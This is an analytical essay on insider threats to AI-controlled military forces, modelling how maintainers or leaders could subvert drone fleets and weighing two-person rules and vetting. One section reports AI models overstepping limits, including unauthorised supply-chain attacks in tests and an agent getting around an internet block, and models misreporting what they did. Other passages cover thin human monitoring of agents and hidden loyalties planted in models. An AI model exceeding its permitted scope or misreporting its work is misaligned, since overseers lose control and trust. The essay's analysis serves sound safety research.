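In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, was the only person with the passwords to a network that carried much of the city government's traffic. His managers moved him to other work and, on 9 July, asked him for the passwords. He refused to give them any that worked. Police arrested him a few days later, but the city still could not get into its own network, partly because he had switched off the usual way of recovering a lost password. On 21 July the mayor, Gavin Newsom, visited Childs in jail and got the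 passwords from him. In 2010 a jury convicted Childs of a computer crime and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

City services kept running throughout, but Childs had disabled his employer's ability to control them. He said that he was protecting the network from people who were not competent to run it. A drone maintainer could say the same, and the drones might keep flying normally while nobody could give them new orders. The case also weakens one of the main advantages of a small staff, that a single police officer can arrest a maintainer who commands nobody. The police did arrest Childs, but the city remained without control of its network for more than a week afterward.

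Davis Lu, a software developer, had worked for the power-management company Eaton since 2007. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. In early August 2019, code he had planted began to crash the company's servers and stop people logging in. He had also written a switch that would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account. On 9 September the company put him on leave and disabled his account, and thousands of employees around the world lost access. In March 2025 a jury convicted him of damaging the company's computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

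Lu's sabotage was also disabling. It lasted about five weeks from the first crashes to the lockout, and the courts took more than five years to resolve the case. He hid it badly, giving the switch that caused the lockout a name that was short for "Is DL enabled in the company's user directory?" But the switch did nothing until the company cut off his access, an ordinary precaution against a suspect, and that set it off. A ruler who purges his maintainers could trigger sabotage in the same way.

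Both men had a grievance against their employer, and neither gained control of anything he did not already run. The episodes at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, come closer to redirecting a system. Its chatbot, Grok, follows the same written instructions in every conversation, so anyone who edits them changes its answers for all users at once.

In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it. On 14 May Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about other subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. The replies stopped within about a day. The company promised to publish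 the instructions, monitor Grok around the clock and prevent employees from changing the instructions without review. It did not name the person responsible.

Outsiders have only xAI's word that these were unauthorised acts by individuals. If the company's account is right, one employee altered what a system told millions of people, and another change of the same sort got through less than three months later. Both changes were easy to notice. Users caught the February one by asking Grok to recite its instructions, and the May one by reading almost any of its replies. A change that affected only one question in a million might have lasted much longer and might never have become public, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often careful people succeed. They do show that employees of no particular rank have been able to change what a system tells millions of people, and that some have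 done so.

### Limits on one person's reach

If Banerjee is right that planting a hidden loyalty in a model is too hard for a lone researcher without strong help from AI, someone who trains a drone fleet's models has much less leverage today than someone who holds the fleet's signing key. This limit may not last, because the leading AI companies are trying to build systems that could give such help. Their engineers would be among the first to use those systems, and an executive could also order the work done.

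Banerjee and Aarne also distinguish tampering that makes a model worse at its job from tampering that makes it serve someone else. They expect routine performance tests to reveal the first kind fairly easily. A maintainer who tried to weaken an army gradually, by making its drones a little slower or less accurate, would therefore run a real risk of being caught before doing serious damage. A maintainer who made the drones serve someone else would be more dangerous, because they could still pass every test.

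Buying from several suppliers limits how far any change can spread. Luttwak writes in *Coup d'État* that in the Congo of the early 1960s, a successful coup in the capital would have won control of only a small part of the country, because other groups held most of the provinces. The plotters would have needed a separate coup in each regional capital. Similarly, a maintainer who wanted control of five fleets from five unrelated companies would have to subvert each fleet separately.

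Dividing a force among several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. If five suppliers each provide a fifth of the force, a maintainer at one of them can still reach 20 per cent of it. In the invented example, 300 maintainers are no more dangerous than 10,000 officers only if each can reach no more than 3 per cent, so 20 per cent is more than six times too much. It is also twice the 10 per cent that Davidson thought might be enough for a coup if the rest of the force stood aside. To get down to 3 per cent, a government would need about 30 separate systems, which would be expensive to maintain and would have trouble working together. The suppliers would also have to be truly independent. If they all used the same cloud service or compiler, a person who controlled it could reach every fleet.

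A cheaper safeguard is to release updates in stages. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to all its customers' computers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, according to Microsoft, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The company then promised to release such updates gradually. A military could do the same, sending each update to 1 per cent of its drones, then to 10 per cent a day later, and to the rest after another wait. An update that grounded drones as soon as they received it would then ground only 1 per cent of them.

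Waiting between the stages of an update protects a force only from harmful changes that take effect immediately. Lu's switch would have passed through every stage without trouble, because it did nothing until the company disabled his account. Harmful code in a drone update could also stay inactive until a certain date, place or signal triggered it. Reviewers might find the code during the delay if they knew what to look for.

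A force at war may also be unable to wait two days for a fix. If an enemy finds a new way to jam its drones, commanders will want the fix on every machine by that evening, so any sensible system will let somebody skip the staged rollout in an emergency. Unless skipping it requires a second person's approval, one person who can declare an update urgent can still change every machine at once.

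## The case that whoever commands the staff is the greater danger

A general or a minister will probably be the one who declares a drone update urgent. The maintainer who then sends it to every machine at once is doing what his superior asked, so a check on his loyalty would find nothing wrong. An engineer with a grudge can ground a fleet, but a president or a chief executive can have the fleet rebuilt to obey him, and can do it openly by instructing a loyal staff.

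### People who only have to ask

Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt a coup with the help of AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. It also considers senior executives the most serious insider threat at an AI company, because they can demand access that an ordinary engineer would have to steal.

One of its invented scenarios shows how little plotting this might take. A country close to war buys AI-controlled robots to replace some of its soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots would then carry out some of his illegal orders, even though no engineer had disobeyed anyone or hidden anything.

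In another scenario, an AI company is building a system to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want the system to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones. Management says this would hurt productivity, and wins the argument. Later the system follows an unethical instruction that no law forbids, such as to build a hidden loyalty into the company's next models.

These stories can't show how likely such events are, but they describe a route to power that background checks would miss, because it works through the staff's obedience. A colonel can't recruit for a coup openly, while a president who asks for robots that obey the president may sound reasonable. He may not be planning a coup when he asks. Forethought notes that leaders would find loyal AI systems useful in their everyday work, and that some people might think of seizing power only once they saw an easy chance.

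### What reluctant subordinates prevent

Forethought calls "human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders" a crucial check on power throughout history. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions without a coup, describes two ways that soldiers, police and intelligence officers restrain a government. If the government treats them too badly, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as a whole organisation. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both restraints.

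A small staff would weaken the first restraint even if every maintainer had a conscience. Soldiers have parents and cousins all over the country, so a government that lets one region go hungry risks unrest among its own troops. Three hundred engineers might come from a handful of universities and live in the same few suburbs. A ruler could treat most of the country badly without hurting anyone the engineers know.

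Maintainers could still refuse orders, but they would have less chance to see what they were refusing. A soldier told to fire on a crowd can see the crowd, while a maintainer might be asked, months earlier, to change which orders the robots accept from the presidential palace, supposedly to speed up responses to terrorism. Once he has made the change, the palace can give the order to fire without asking him.

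Heather Roff looks at the same restraint from the ruler's side in her article for Duck of Minerva. She starts from selectorate theory, in which a leader depends on a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps him in office. Normally he has to give them money, status or policies they like. He would not have to reward autonomous weapons, which could find and punish opponents if linked to systems that track people's movements and social media. He could even use the weapons to frighten the coalition into supporting him. Human enforcers, by contrast, are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", so regimes that depend on them are always precarious.

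Roff considers the objection that rulers need large institutions whose members expect to benefit. She accepts that this has been true so far, but answers that no regime has had weapons of this kind. She also grants that people might eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. Whether an uprising succeeded would depend on the regime's money and technology, so she is describing an incentive for rulers to buy such weapons more than predicting that the weapons will work.

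Her argument leaves out the maintainers. Weapons don't have to be paid, but the people who sign their software might ask for a raise, and a ruler who can't issue an update without them has to keep them content. Autonomous weapons would therefore leave him with a much smaller coalition to satisfy, but he would still have one unless the weapons needed no human maintenance.

### When more loyalty does more harm

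Some invented numbers show when a staff more loyal to the ruler leaves the citizens worse off.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a maintainer will sabotage the force of a lawfully elected president over the next ten years. The president replaces the staff with people personally loyal to him, which cuts the chance to 2 per cent. But the old staff would have blocked an illegal order to keep him in power about half the time, and the new staff never would.

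Whether the citizens are safer depends on how likely he is to give such an order. If that chance is 10 per cent, the overall risk that he gives the order and it succeeds rises from 5 per cent with the old staff to 10 per cent with the new one. The risk of sabotage falls by eight percentage points, so the change makes the citizens slightly safer. They become less safe only if the chance that he gives the order is above 16 per cent.

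That result assumes both events are equally bad. San Francisco got its passwords back from Terry Childs in less than two weeks, whereas a president whose army never refuses him might stay in office for decades. If citizens consider the illegal order ten times worse than the sabotage, the threshold drops from 16 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Many people would disagree about whether their own president's chance of giving such an order is above or below that, and no investigation of the engineers can settle the disagreement.

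An illegal order that keeps the president in power does not harm him, so he considers only the fall in the risk of sabotage from 10 per cent to 2. Even a president who would never give such an order can leave citizens worse off, because his successor inherits a staff and a force that are not used to refusing orders.

### An order to switch off Starlink

A company's technicians reportedly carried out its owner's order in the middle of a war. Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, connected Ukrainian soldiers, drones and artillery after the Russian invasion of 2022. Reuters (2025) reported that during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said the staff complied and switched off at least a hundred terminals. One of them said Nicolls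 had told his colleagues, "We have to do this."

Drones watching Russian positions went dark, and artillery units that relied on Starlink struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed because of the outage. Ukraine later retook the town. A signals specialist remembered the outage lasting several hours, while a drone expert remembered it lasting several days.

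SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. Musk and Nicolls did not respond to Reuters. In March 2025, Musk had written of shutting off the service, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence is better for the outage than for the order, because Ukrainians who lost their connection gave their names, while the people who described the order were anonymous. The episode is separate from a better-known story about Crimea, in which Musk said he had only turned down a Ukrainian request to provide coverage.

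If the account is right, Musk cut communications on a battlefield by giving an instruction to one engineer. Some employees were shocked, but Reuters reported no refusals. SpaceX's staff in California watched hexagons go dark on a map, whereas the Soviet soldiers of 1991 would have had to advance on a crowd outside parliament.

One case can't show how technicians usually behave. If engineers had talked an owner out of such an order, there would have been no outage for reporters to investigate. The staff may also have thought Musk was right. The three sources believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack, and some senior American officials had similar fears. And SpaceX's engineers worked for a company serving a foreign country and had sworn no oath to Ukraine's constitution, so their obedience is weak evidence of what they would do if an American president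 told them to cut off Congress.

Vetting all of Ukraine's officers and technicians would not have prevented this, because the order came from a man Ukraine did not employ. Poland, which has paid for about half of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, also uses other satellite systems. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that a country at war wants backup systems in case one fails.

The staff also mattered because they could reveal what they were told to do. Reuters interviewed more than three dozen people, including current and former SpaceX employees, and the public learned of the order because some of the people who knew about it eventually talked. That was nearly three years too late for the troops near Beryslav, but an owner who expects his staff to talk has a reason to be careful. If AI systems had carried out the order, perhaps only the owner would have known about it. Forethought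 proposes building AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. This safeguard would replace part of the check that staff provide, if the person giving the orders allowed anyone to install it.

### Whether a ruler will need maintainers at all

A ruler could stop depending on maintainers if AI systems did their work. AI companies offer the best evidence on how soon that might happen, because they are trying to automate much of their own engineering.

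*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the most recent figures, nearly all from AI companies' own voluntary reports. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents, and they want governments to make AI companies disclose more. They say that most of the decisive evidence was blacked out in the most extensive independent assessment so far.

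Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, now writes more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. It also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the work. OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents for each workday of human labour.

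These figures are a better measure of how much work the AI systems do than of how much that work matters. The remaining 10 per cent of the code might include the hardest parts. None of the figures concerns a military, and a company that lets an AI model write its code can still have humans control the signing keys.

People at these companies still choose the direction of research and approve the most important decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. But they look at very little of what the AI agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Since the software flags only one or two records in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people read at most about one record in a million.

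The people who make the final decisions are mostly senior: chief executives, chief scientists, and the officers and committees responsible for safety. If that pattern holds, automation will remove many of the people who might refuse an order before it removes the people who give them. The companies expect AI systems to be able to develop their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. This forecast deserves some suspicion because it concerns their own products, but AI has been taking over their work quickly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warned that a company that automated its research privately might gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

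A ruler could try to copy the arrangement by having AI agents write the updates, manage the permissions and read the logs while he kept the signing key himself. No engineer could then sell the key or refuse to use it. But unless he was an unusually good programmer, he would be approving changes he didn't understand, on the advice of the same kind of system that wrote them. With no staff left to disobey him, he would also have nobody to warn him that an update was dangerous.

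### AI systems that exceed their instructions

Kulveit and colleagues write that governments might prefer AI systems to human officials because AI systems don't take bribes, build up independent power or defy their superiors out of conviction. But these advantages hold only if people can control the systems, and events in 2026 suggest that AI companies can't yet do so reliably.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on what went wrong. The model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

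The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. A military would face the same trade-off. An AI system that asked permission at every obstacle would be little use for urgent repairs, while one that never asked might make changes nobody had requested.

Earlier tests had found a similar problem in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, put the model through simulated cybersecurity exercises. It completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was outside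 its permitted scope but went ahead on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it.

The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it said the model might have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The percentages therefore don't show how often the released product would do this. Still, the results would not reassure a ruler who had replaced his maintainers because he feared tampered software.

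OpenAI has had trouble outside simulations too. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and queried a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The query seems to have done little damage, but an agent that controlled a drone fleet's updates could reach every drone in that time. Pistillo and colleagues also report that agents have tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

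None of these systems was secretly working for a person, as far as anyone has reported, and none was defending the law. An engineer who refuses to remove a safeguard against firing on demonstrators protects the demonstrators, but an AI system that ignores the limits of its task might remove that safeguard because it was slowing the task down. Automating the staff could therefore remove the public's protection against the ruler without giving him the obedience he wanted.

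For now, rulers have a selfish reason to keep some human maintainers, because somebody has to notice when the AI systems go wrong and be able to stop them. That person will need much of the access that made maintainers dangerous.

### Leaders still act through people

The best reply to all this is that a leader can do very little alone until automation is complete. Musk needed Nicolls, and Nicolls needed his colleagues. Forethought accepts that even dictators rely on other people today, and it does not expect full automation to come all at once. As long as a leader needs his staff, he is only as dangerous as they allow, and their loyalty remains the worry. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view, since researchers raised concerns during testing and the company dropped a product it was about to launch.

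But those researchers were raising concerns with managers whose job was to hear them. A leader who wants something illegal can choose whom to ask. If one engineer refuses, he can ask another, although everyone who refuses will know what he wanted. He can also ask people he hired for their loyalty to him. Needing human help protects the constitution only if some of the people he needs would refuse.

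A president may also not need much help, since part of a military can be enough for a coup if the rest stays out. He might control the robots that guard the capital but have no influence over the submarines. Even if the people who maintain the submarines were fully devoted to the constitution, they would have no way to stop him.

The reply is strongest as an argument about timing, because maintainers can insist on limits while their superiors still depend on them, and those limits may last after the maintainers are no longer needed. Forethought recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even when AI systems could replace them, and that separate human teams control different stages of the work. More tentatively, it suggests a rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising.

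Rules like these slow the process down by keeping people in it even after it could run without them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude spends about 80 per cent of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person. A company racing its rivals or an army at war will want to shorten that wait.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It puts more hope in those he can't remove alone, such as the terms on which an AI company supplies a government. A president who wanted to use the company's systems to stay in office illegally would need the company to agree to change those terms. But a company strong enough to refuse a president has an owner or a chief executive, and the account of the Starlink shutdown suggests that his engineers may do what he tells them.

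## How many disloyal people it takes

An owner doesn't need disloyal engineers to carry out his orders, but a plot against the ruler does need disloyal people. Whether a small staff is safer depends largely on how many the plot needs.

Let *n* be the number of people on the staff, *p* the chance that any one of them is disloyal to the ruler, and *k* the number of disloyal people a plot needs. (This *p* is not the colonel's estimate of a coup's chances.) If one maintainer can sign an update alone, *k* is one. A two-person rule raises it to two. The values of *p* and all the other inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a force of this kind.

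### Traitors among 300

If people turn disloyal independently of one another, the binomial formula gives the chance that the staff contains at least *k* disloyal people:

P(at least k) = 1 − Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = 0 to j = k − 1

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n, so the sum is the chance of having fewer than k traitors.

With 300 maintainers and a *p* of 0.1 per cent, the chance that all of them are loyal is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent. The chance of at least one traitor is therefore 26 per cent. The chance of two or more is 3.7 per cent, and of three or more, 0.36 per cent.

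If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one traitor is 95 per cent, of at least two 80 per cent, and of at least three 58 per cent. A two-person rule looked strong at 0.1 per cent, but it offers little protection at 1 per cent because the staff will probably contain two traitors.

The expected number of traitors, *n* times *p*, explains the difference. In a staff of 300, it is 0.3 when *p* is 0.1 per cent, so a second traitor would be rare, and three when *p* is 1 per cent. A two-person rule therefore gives a ruler less protection as the staff grows, even if nobody's loyalty changes. If urgent repairs push the number of people with access from 300 to 900, the chance of at least two traitors at the lower *p* rises from 3.7 to 23 per cent. Turnover has a similar effect. If 30 of the 300 maintainers leave each year and are replaced, 600 people will have held access after ten years, and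 the chance that at least one was disloyal is 45 per cent at the same *p*.

A traitor on the staff may never act, because he fears prison or is waiting for a moment that never comes. If *p* is 1 per cent but only one traitor in ten would ever act, the chance that the staff contains someone who would act is the same as if *p* were 0.1 per cent and every traitor would act.

### What a second signature changes

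Two disloyal maintainers must also be able to sign for the same system. Suppose the 300 maintain 20 systems with five signers each, as in the arrangement described earlier, and a system accepts any update that two of its signers approve. A traitor who signs for the submarines cannot help one who signs for the drones. At a *p* of 0.1 per cent, the chance that any system has two disloyal signers is 0.02 per cent. If one signature were enough, the chance of a disloyal signer somewhere would be 9.5 per cent, so the two-signature rule cuts the risk nearly 500-fold. At a *p* of 1 per cent, the rule still cuts the risk from 63 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

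These figures hold only if the second signer reads what he signs. If signers approve one update in five unread, a lone traitor who tries once has a 20 per cent chance of getting through. The 9.5 per cent risk then falls only to 1.9 per cent, almost a hundred times the risk from two traitors on the same system. A ruler in that position would reduce the risk far more by making his signers read the updates than by requiring a third signature.

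Nuclear security researchers have long disagreed about how much people slacken when others share their job. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure, partly because each guard relies on the others. In one of his examples, every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of each of the others, and six guards provide no protection at all. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, assumed instead that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its previous level. Protection then rises far above the highest level in Sagan's example and never collapses. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which assumption was right.

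He also noted that a staff can be too small for a two-person rule. If five signers cover three shifts, someone will be alone at night. Extra guards also limit the harm a traitor can do more than extra signers do. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers may lose them the fight, while one among 20 makes little difference because the other 19 can still shoot. If any two signers are enough to approve something, 19 loyal signers can't stop a disloyal pair unless they can veto what the pair approves.

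Requiring a second signature also makes a ruler's unlawful orders more likely to fail. Suppose each of a system's five signers has an even chance of refusing such an order. If any one signature is enough, the order fails only if all five refuse, which happens 3 per cent of the time. If the system needs two signatures, the order fails when at least four refuse, or 19 per cent of the time. If it needs all five, the order fails 97 per cent of the time. A ruler may therefore prefer not to require more signatures, even though the rule would protect him from his staff, because it would also make it harder for him to violate the constitution.

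### Why officers' plots are easier to catch

An army with 10,000 officers and a *p* of 1 per cent has about 100 disloyal officers, so a plotter there has many possible allies, but he has to find them. Singh's account of coordination implies that he also needs other officers to believe the plot will win, and he can't persuade many of them without talking to some.

Suppose a plotter has to make 50 approaches, and each carries a 5 per cent risk that the other man reports him or the secret police hear of it. The chance that all 50 go undetected is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. Like the earlier results, this one is sensitive to its inputs. If the risk per approach were 1 per cent, the chance would be 61 per cent.

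In *Of Conspiracies*, a chapter of his early sixteenth-century *Discourses on Livy*, Niccolò Machiavelli discussed how plots are betrayed. A plotter looks for recruits among people who are discontented with the prince, but a discontented man who learns of the plot can become contented by selling the secret. Machiavelli thought it impossible to keep a secret once more than three or four people knew it. He allowed for exceptions, such as the Pazzi plot against the Medici in Florence, which stayed secret until the attack although more than 50 people knew of it.

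He advised telling the accomplices nothing until the moment of action, when they would have no time to inform on anyone. He claimed that everyone who did this escaped detection beforehand and, in practice, succeeded. His examples come mostly from ancient histories, which are unlikely to record every failure. Still, the method would nearly eliminate the risk of approaching each accomplice, and it may help explain why so many coup plots since 1950 got as far as an open attempt.

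Keeping a secret among people who already know it may be much easier. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated how often insiders leak secrets, using three that were exposed: the NSA's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 to 245 leaks per million insiders per year. Even at the highest rate, a group of 50 would have only about a 1.2 per cent chance of a leak in a year.

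That estimate is probably too low for a coup. Grimes deliberately used high guesses for how many people knew each secret, such as the entire staff of the NSA, which lowers the estimated leak rate. His insiders also already belonged to the organisation whose secret they kept, and nobody had to ask them to commit treason, which is the dangerous part for an officer plotting a coup.

A disloyal signer in the 20-system arrangement can get the second signature he needs from only four colleagues. At a *p* of 0.1 per cent, the chance that any of the four is disloyal is 0.4 per cent. Even if he could approach all of them at the same 5 per cent risk each, and so go undetected 81 per cent of the time, he would almost certainly find no accomplice. The main obstacle for maintainers is therefore the scarcity of traitors, rather than the difficulty of coordinating that holds officers back.

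If one signature is enough, neither obstacle exists. Machiavelli's solitary plotter "runs no risk before executing his design", because he has told nobody who could betray him. Machiavelli also thought few such men would act, since almost none survived the attempt. That deterrent is weaker for a maintainer, who doesn't have to be near his target as a prince's assassin did, and can set his code to run next month, when he will be abroad.

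### When one grievance turns many people

So far each maintainer has turned disloyal, or not, for his own reasons, but people who work in the same building hear the same news. Suppose instead that nobody turns alone, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that turns a tenth of the staff, such as an order to bomb a city where many of them grew up. The average *p* is still 1 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.1 per cent. But the staff will contain either no traitors or about 30, so the chances of at least one, at least two and at least three traitors are all about 1 per cent.

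| How maintainers turn (invented figures, staff of 300) | At least one traitor | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, 0.1 per cent each | 26% | 3.7% | 0.36% |
| Together, through one shared grievance | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Both | 27% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

A ruler whose system accepts a single signature should prefer a shared grievance to people turning separately, because the grievance is much less likely to leave him with any traitor at all. But a two-person rule adds almost no protection against a shared grievance. In the 20-system arrangement, requiring two signatures lowers the risk from the grievance only from 1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, which is 40 times the risk from two signers who turned separately. If any of the 300 can sign together and both kinds of disloyalty are possible, requiring a second and third signature reduces the risk a good deal, but requiring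 more leaves it at about 1 per cent until the rule requires more than 30.

Engineers who build machines with spare parts face the same problem, because a single cause can disable several parts at once. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, says that typically one in ten failures has a common cause, and that adding more than two or three identical spares usually gains little. The remedy is to use spares with different technologies and manufacturers, and to keep them apart. A ruler could likewise take his second signer from a different organisation in another city. A cancelled bonus at the first organisation would then not affect the second signer, but news of a massacre would reach both.

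Shared grievances have turned bodyguards against the rulers they protect. In June 1984 Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India, sent the army against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, recount that officials then suggested keeping her Sikh bodyguards on the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. That October two of her Sikh guards, a long-serving favourite and a newcomer, killed her together. Moving every Sikh guard would have stopped these two, but it would also have insulted the loyal ones and might have given them a grievance.

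Workplace grievances are perhaps more common. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged their employers' computer systems, in which 92 per cent of the cases followed a bad event at work such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Such an event usually affects one person, but a mass staff cut like the one the NSA announced in 2013 affects many at once.

People who design security systems tend to overlook the threat of insiders working together. Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders acting together. Yet conspiracies made up about a tenth of the cases in one database of insider crime. Some of the conspirators may have recruited one another for money, so the figure does not measure how often a shared grievance was the cause.

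Outsiders can also force two loyal people to cooperate. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves took the managers' families hostage and made both men help. (Prosecutors later charged one of them as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him.) In the model, this plot would succeed even if *p* were zero. A small staff helps kidnappers as well as a ruler's investigators because the list of names is short.

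### Small groups and informers

The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to think a small staff is more dangerous than the binomial formula suggests. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) he observed that when a group wants something that will benefit all its members, each would rather let the others provide it. In a large group one person's effort hardly matters, so most people do nothing, but in a small group each member's share of the benefit may be large enough to make him act. Olson added that if any one member would gain even by providing the benefit alone, somebody presumably will.

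If 10,000 officers dislike the ruler, each can wait for the others to take the risk. But if a maintainer dislikes the ruler and a colleague already has one of the two signatures the plot needs, the maintainer knows it will fail without him. Three hundred engineers are also much more likely than the officers to know which of their colleagues are angry.

Other scholars have challenged Olson's view of group size. Oliver and Marwell (1988) point out that a large group has more resources and more people who might contribute them. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models groups that compete for a prize, where each extra hour of effort is harder for a member than the last. A hundred people can therefore each give one hour more easily than ten people can each give ten. If the burden on a member rises at least as steeply as the square of the effort, larger groups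 are more likely to win, even when the members have to divide the prize among themselves.

This objection fits a strike or a campaign better than a secret plot. Signing a malicious update takes almost no effort but risks prison, and each further accomplice increases that risk rather than spreading it. For plots that need two or three people, Olson's argument seems the better guide.

The ruler can put informers in a small group, and he needs fewer of them than in a large one. If ten of the 300 maintainers secretly report to him, a plotter who sounds out five colleagues at random has a 16 per cent chance of speaking to an informer. To cover 10,000 officers as densely, the ruler would need about 333 informers. But the informers among the maintainers would have to be competent engineers, or their colleagues would soon wonder why they had been hired. A plotter who has worked with the same people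 for years would also choose colleagues he trusts, so his chance of speaking to an informer would probably be lower than 16 per cent.

Informers also become less useful as a plot needs fewer people. A maintainer who needs one accomplice may speak to only one person, with about a 3 per cent chance of choosing an informer. A two-person rule makes the ruler's informers more valuable because it forces a traitor to talk to someone. Without the rule, a person who can act alone has nothing to organise, so the advantage Olson attributes to small groups also matters little.

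### Which numbers a ruler could find out

A ruler can measure *n* by counting the accounts with privileged access, though the count needs to be more careful than the NSA's was before Snowden. He can work out *k* from the design of the system and then test it. Bunn and Sagan advise nuclear managers to set up "red teams" that look for ways a group of insiders could beat the safeguards. A military could ask one trusted engineer, and then two, to try to get a harmless but forbidden change onto a test drone. It could also slip faulty updates into the queue to find out how often the second signer reads them.

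Such tests would probably make the staff look more careful than they usually are, because signers who expected a test that week would read more closely. Bunn describes exercises at American nuclear sites in which mock attackers fight the guards with laser weapons, and notes that the guards know when the exercise is happening.

The risk of exposure is harder to test. The ruler could send people to pretend to recruit maintainers for a plot, and count how many maintainers report them. But once the staff found out, they might report every careless joke, or stop trusting one another and resent him for it.

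Measuring *p* is harder still. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that insider threats are "low-probability, high-consequence events", and rare events leave few records to count. If *p* were 1 per cent, a staff of 300 would have a 5 per cent chance of containing no traitor, and at 0.5 per cent the chance would be 22 per cent. So a ruler who has never had a traitor among 300 maintainers can be fairly confident that *p* is below 1 per cent, but he cannot tell whether it is 0.5 or 0.1 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1 per cent, he would need clean records for 3,000 people, ten times his staff. He would also have to be sure that he had noticed every traitor. An officer corps of 10,000 would give him enough people to make such an estimate.

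Personnel records, however many there were, would not reveal the chance of a shared grievance, because such a grievance affects the whole staff at once. If the chance is 1 per cent in any decade, the first such grievance would come after about a thousand years on average. The ruler can also change that chance, since the event that turns 30 people against him at once may be an order he has not yet given.

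## What vetting and monitoring catch

A ruler who cannot measure how many of his engineers are disloyal can still look for those who are. The case for a small staff depends heavily on this search, which is useful only if investigators can tell disloyal engineers from loyal ones.

### False alarms among 300 people

The polygraph, or lie detector, is a clear example of the difficulty because scientists have studied how often it is wrong. An examiner records a person's heart rate and other bodily reactions during questioning and infers from the changes whether the person is lying. American security agencies use it to screen employees who handle secrets.

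The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example in which an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten, 1,598 loyal employees fail it too, about 200 for every spy caught. If they set it more leniently, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

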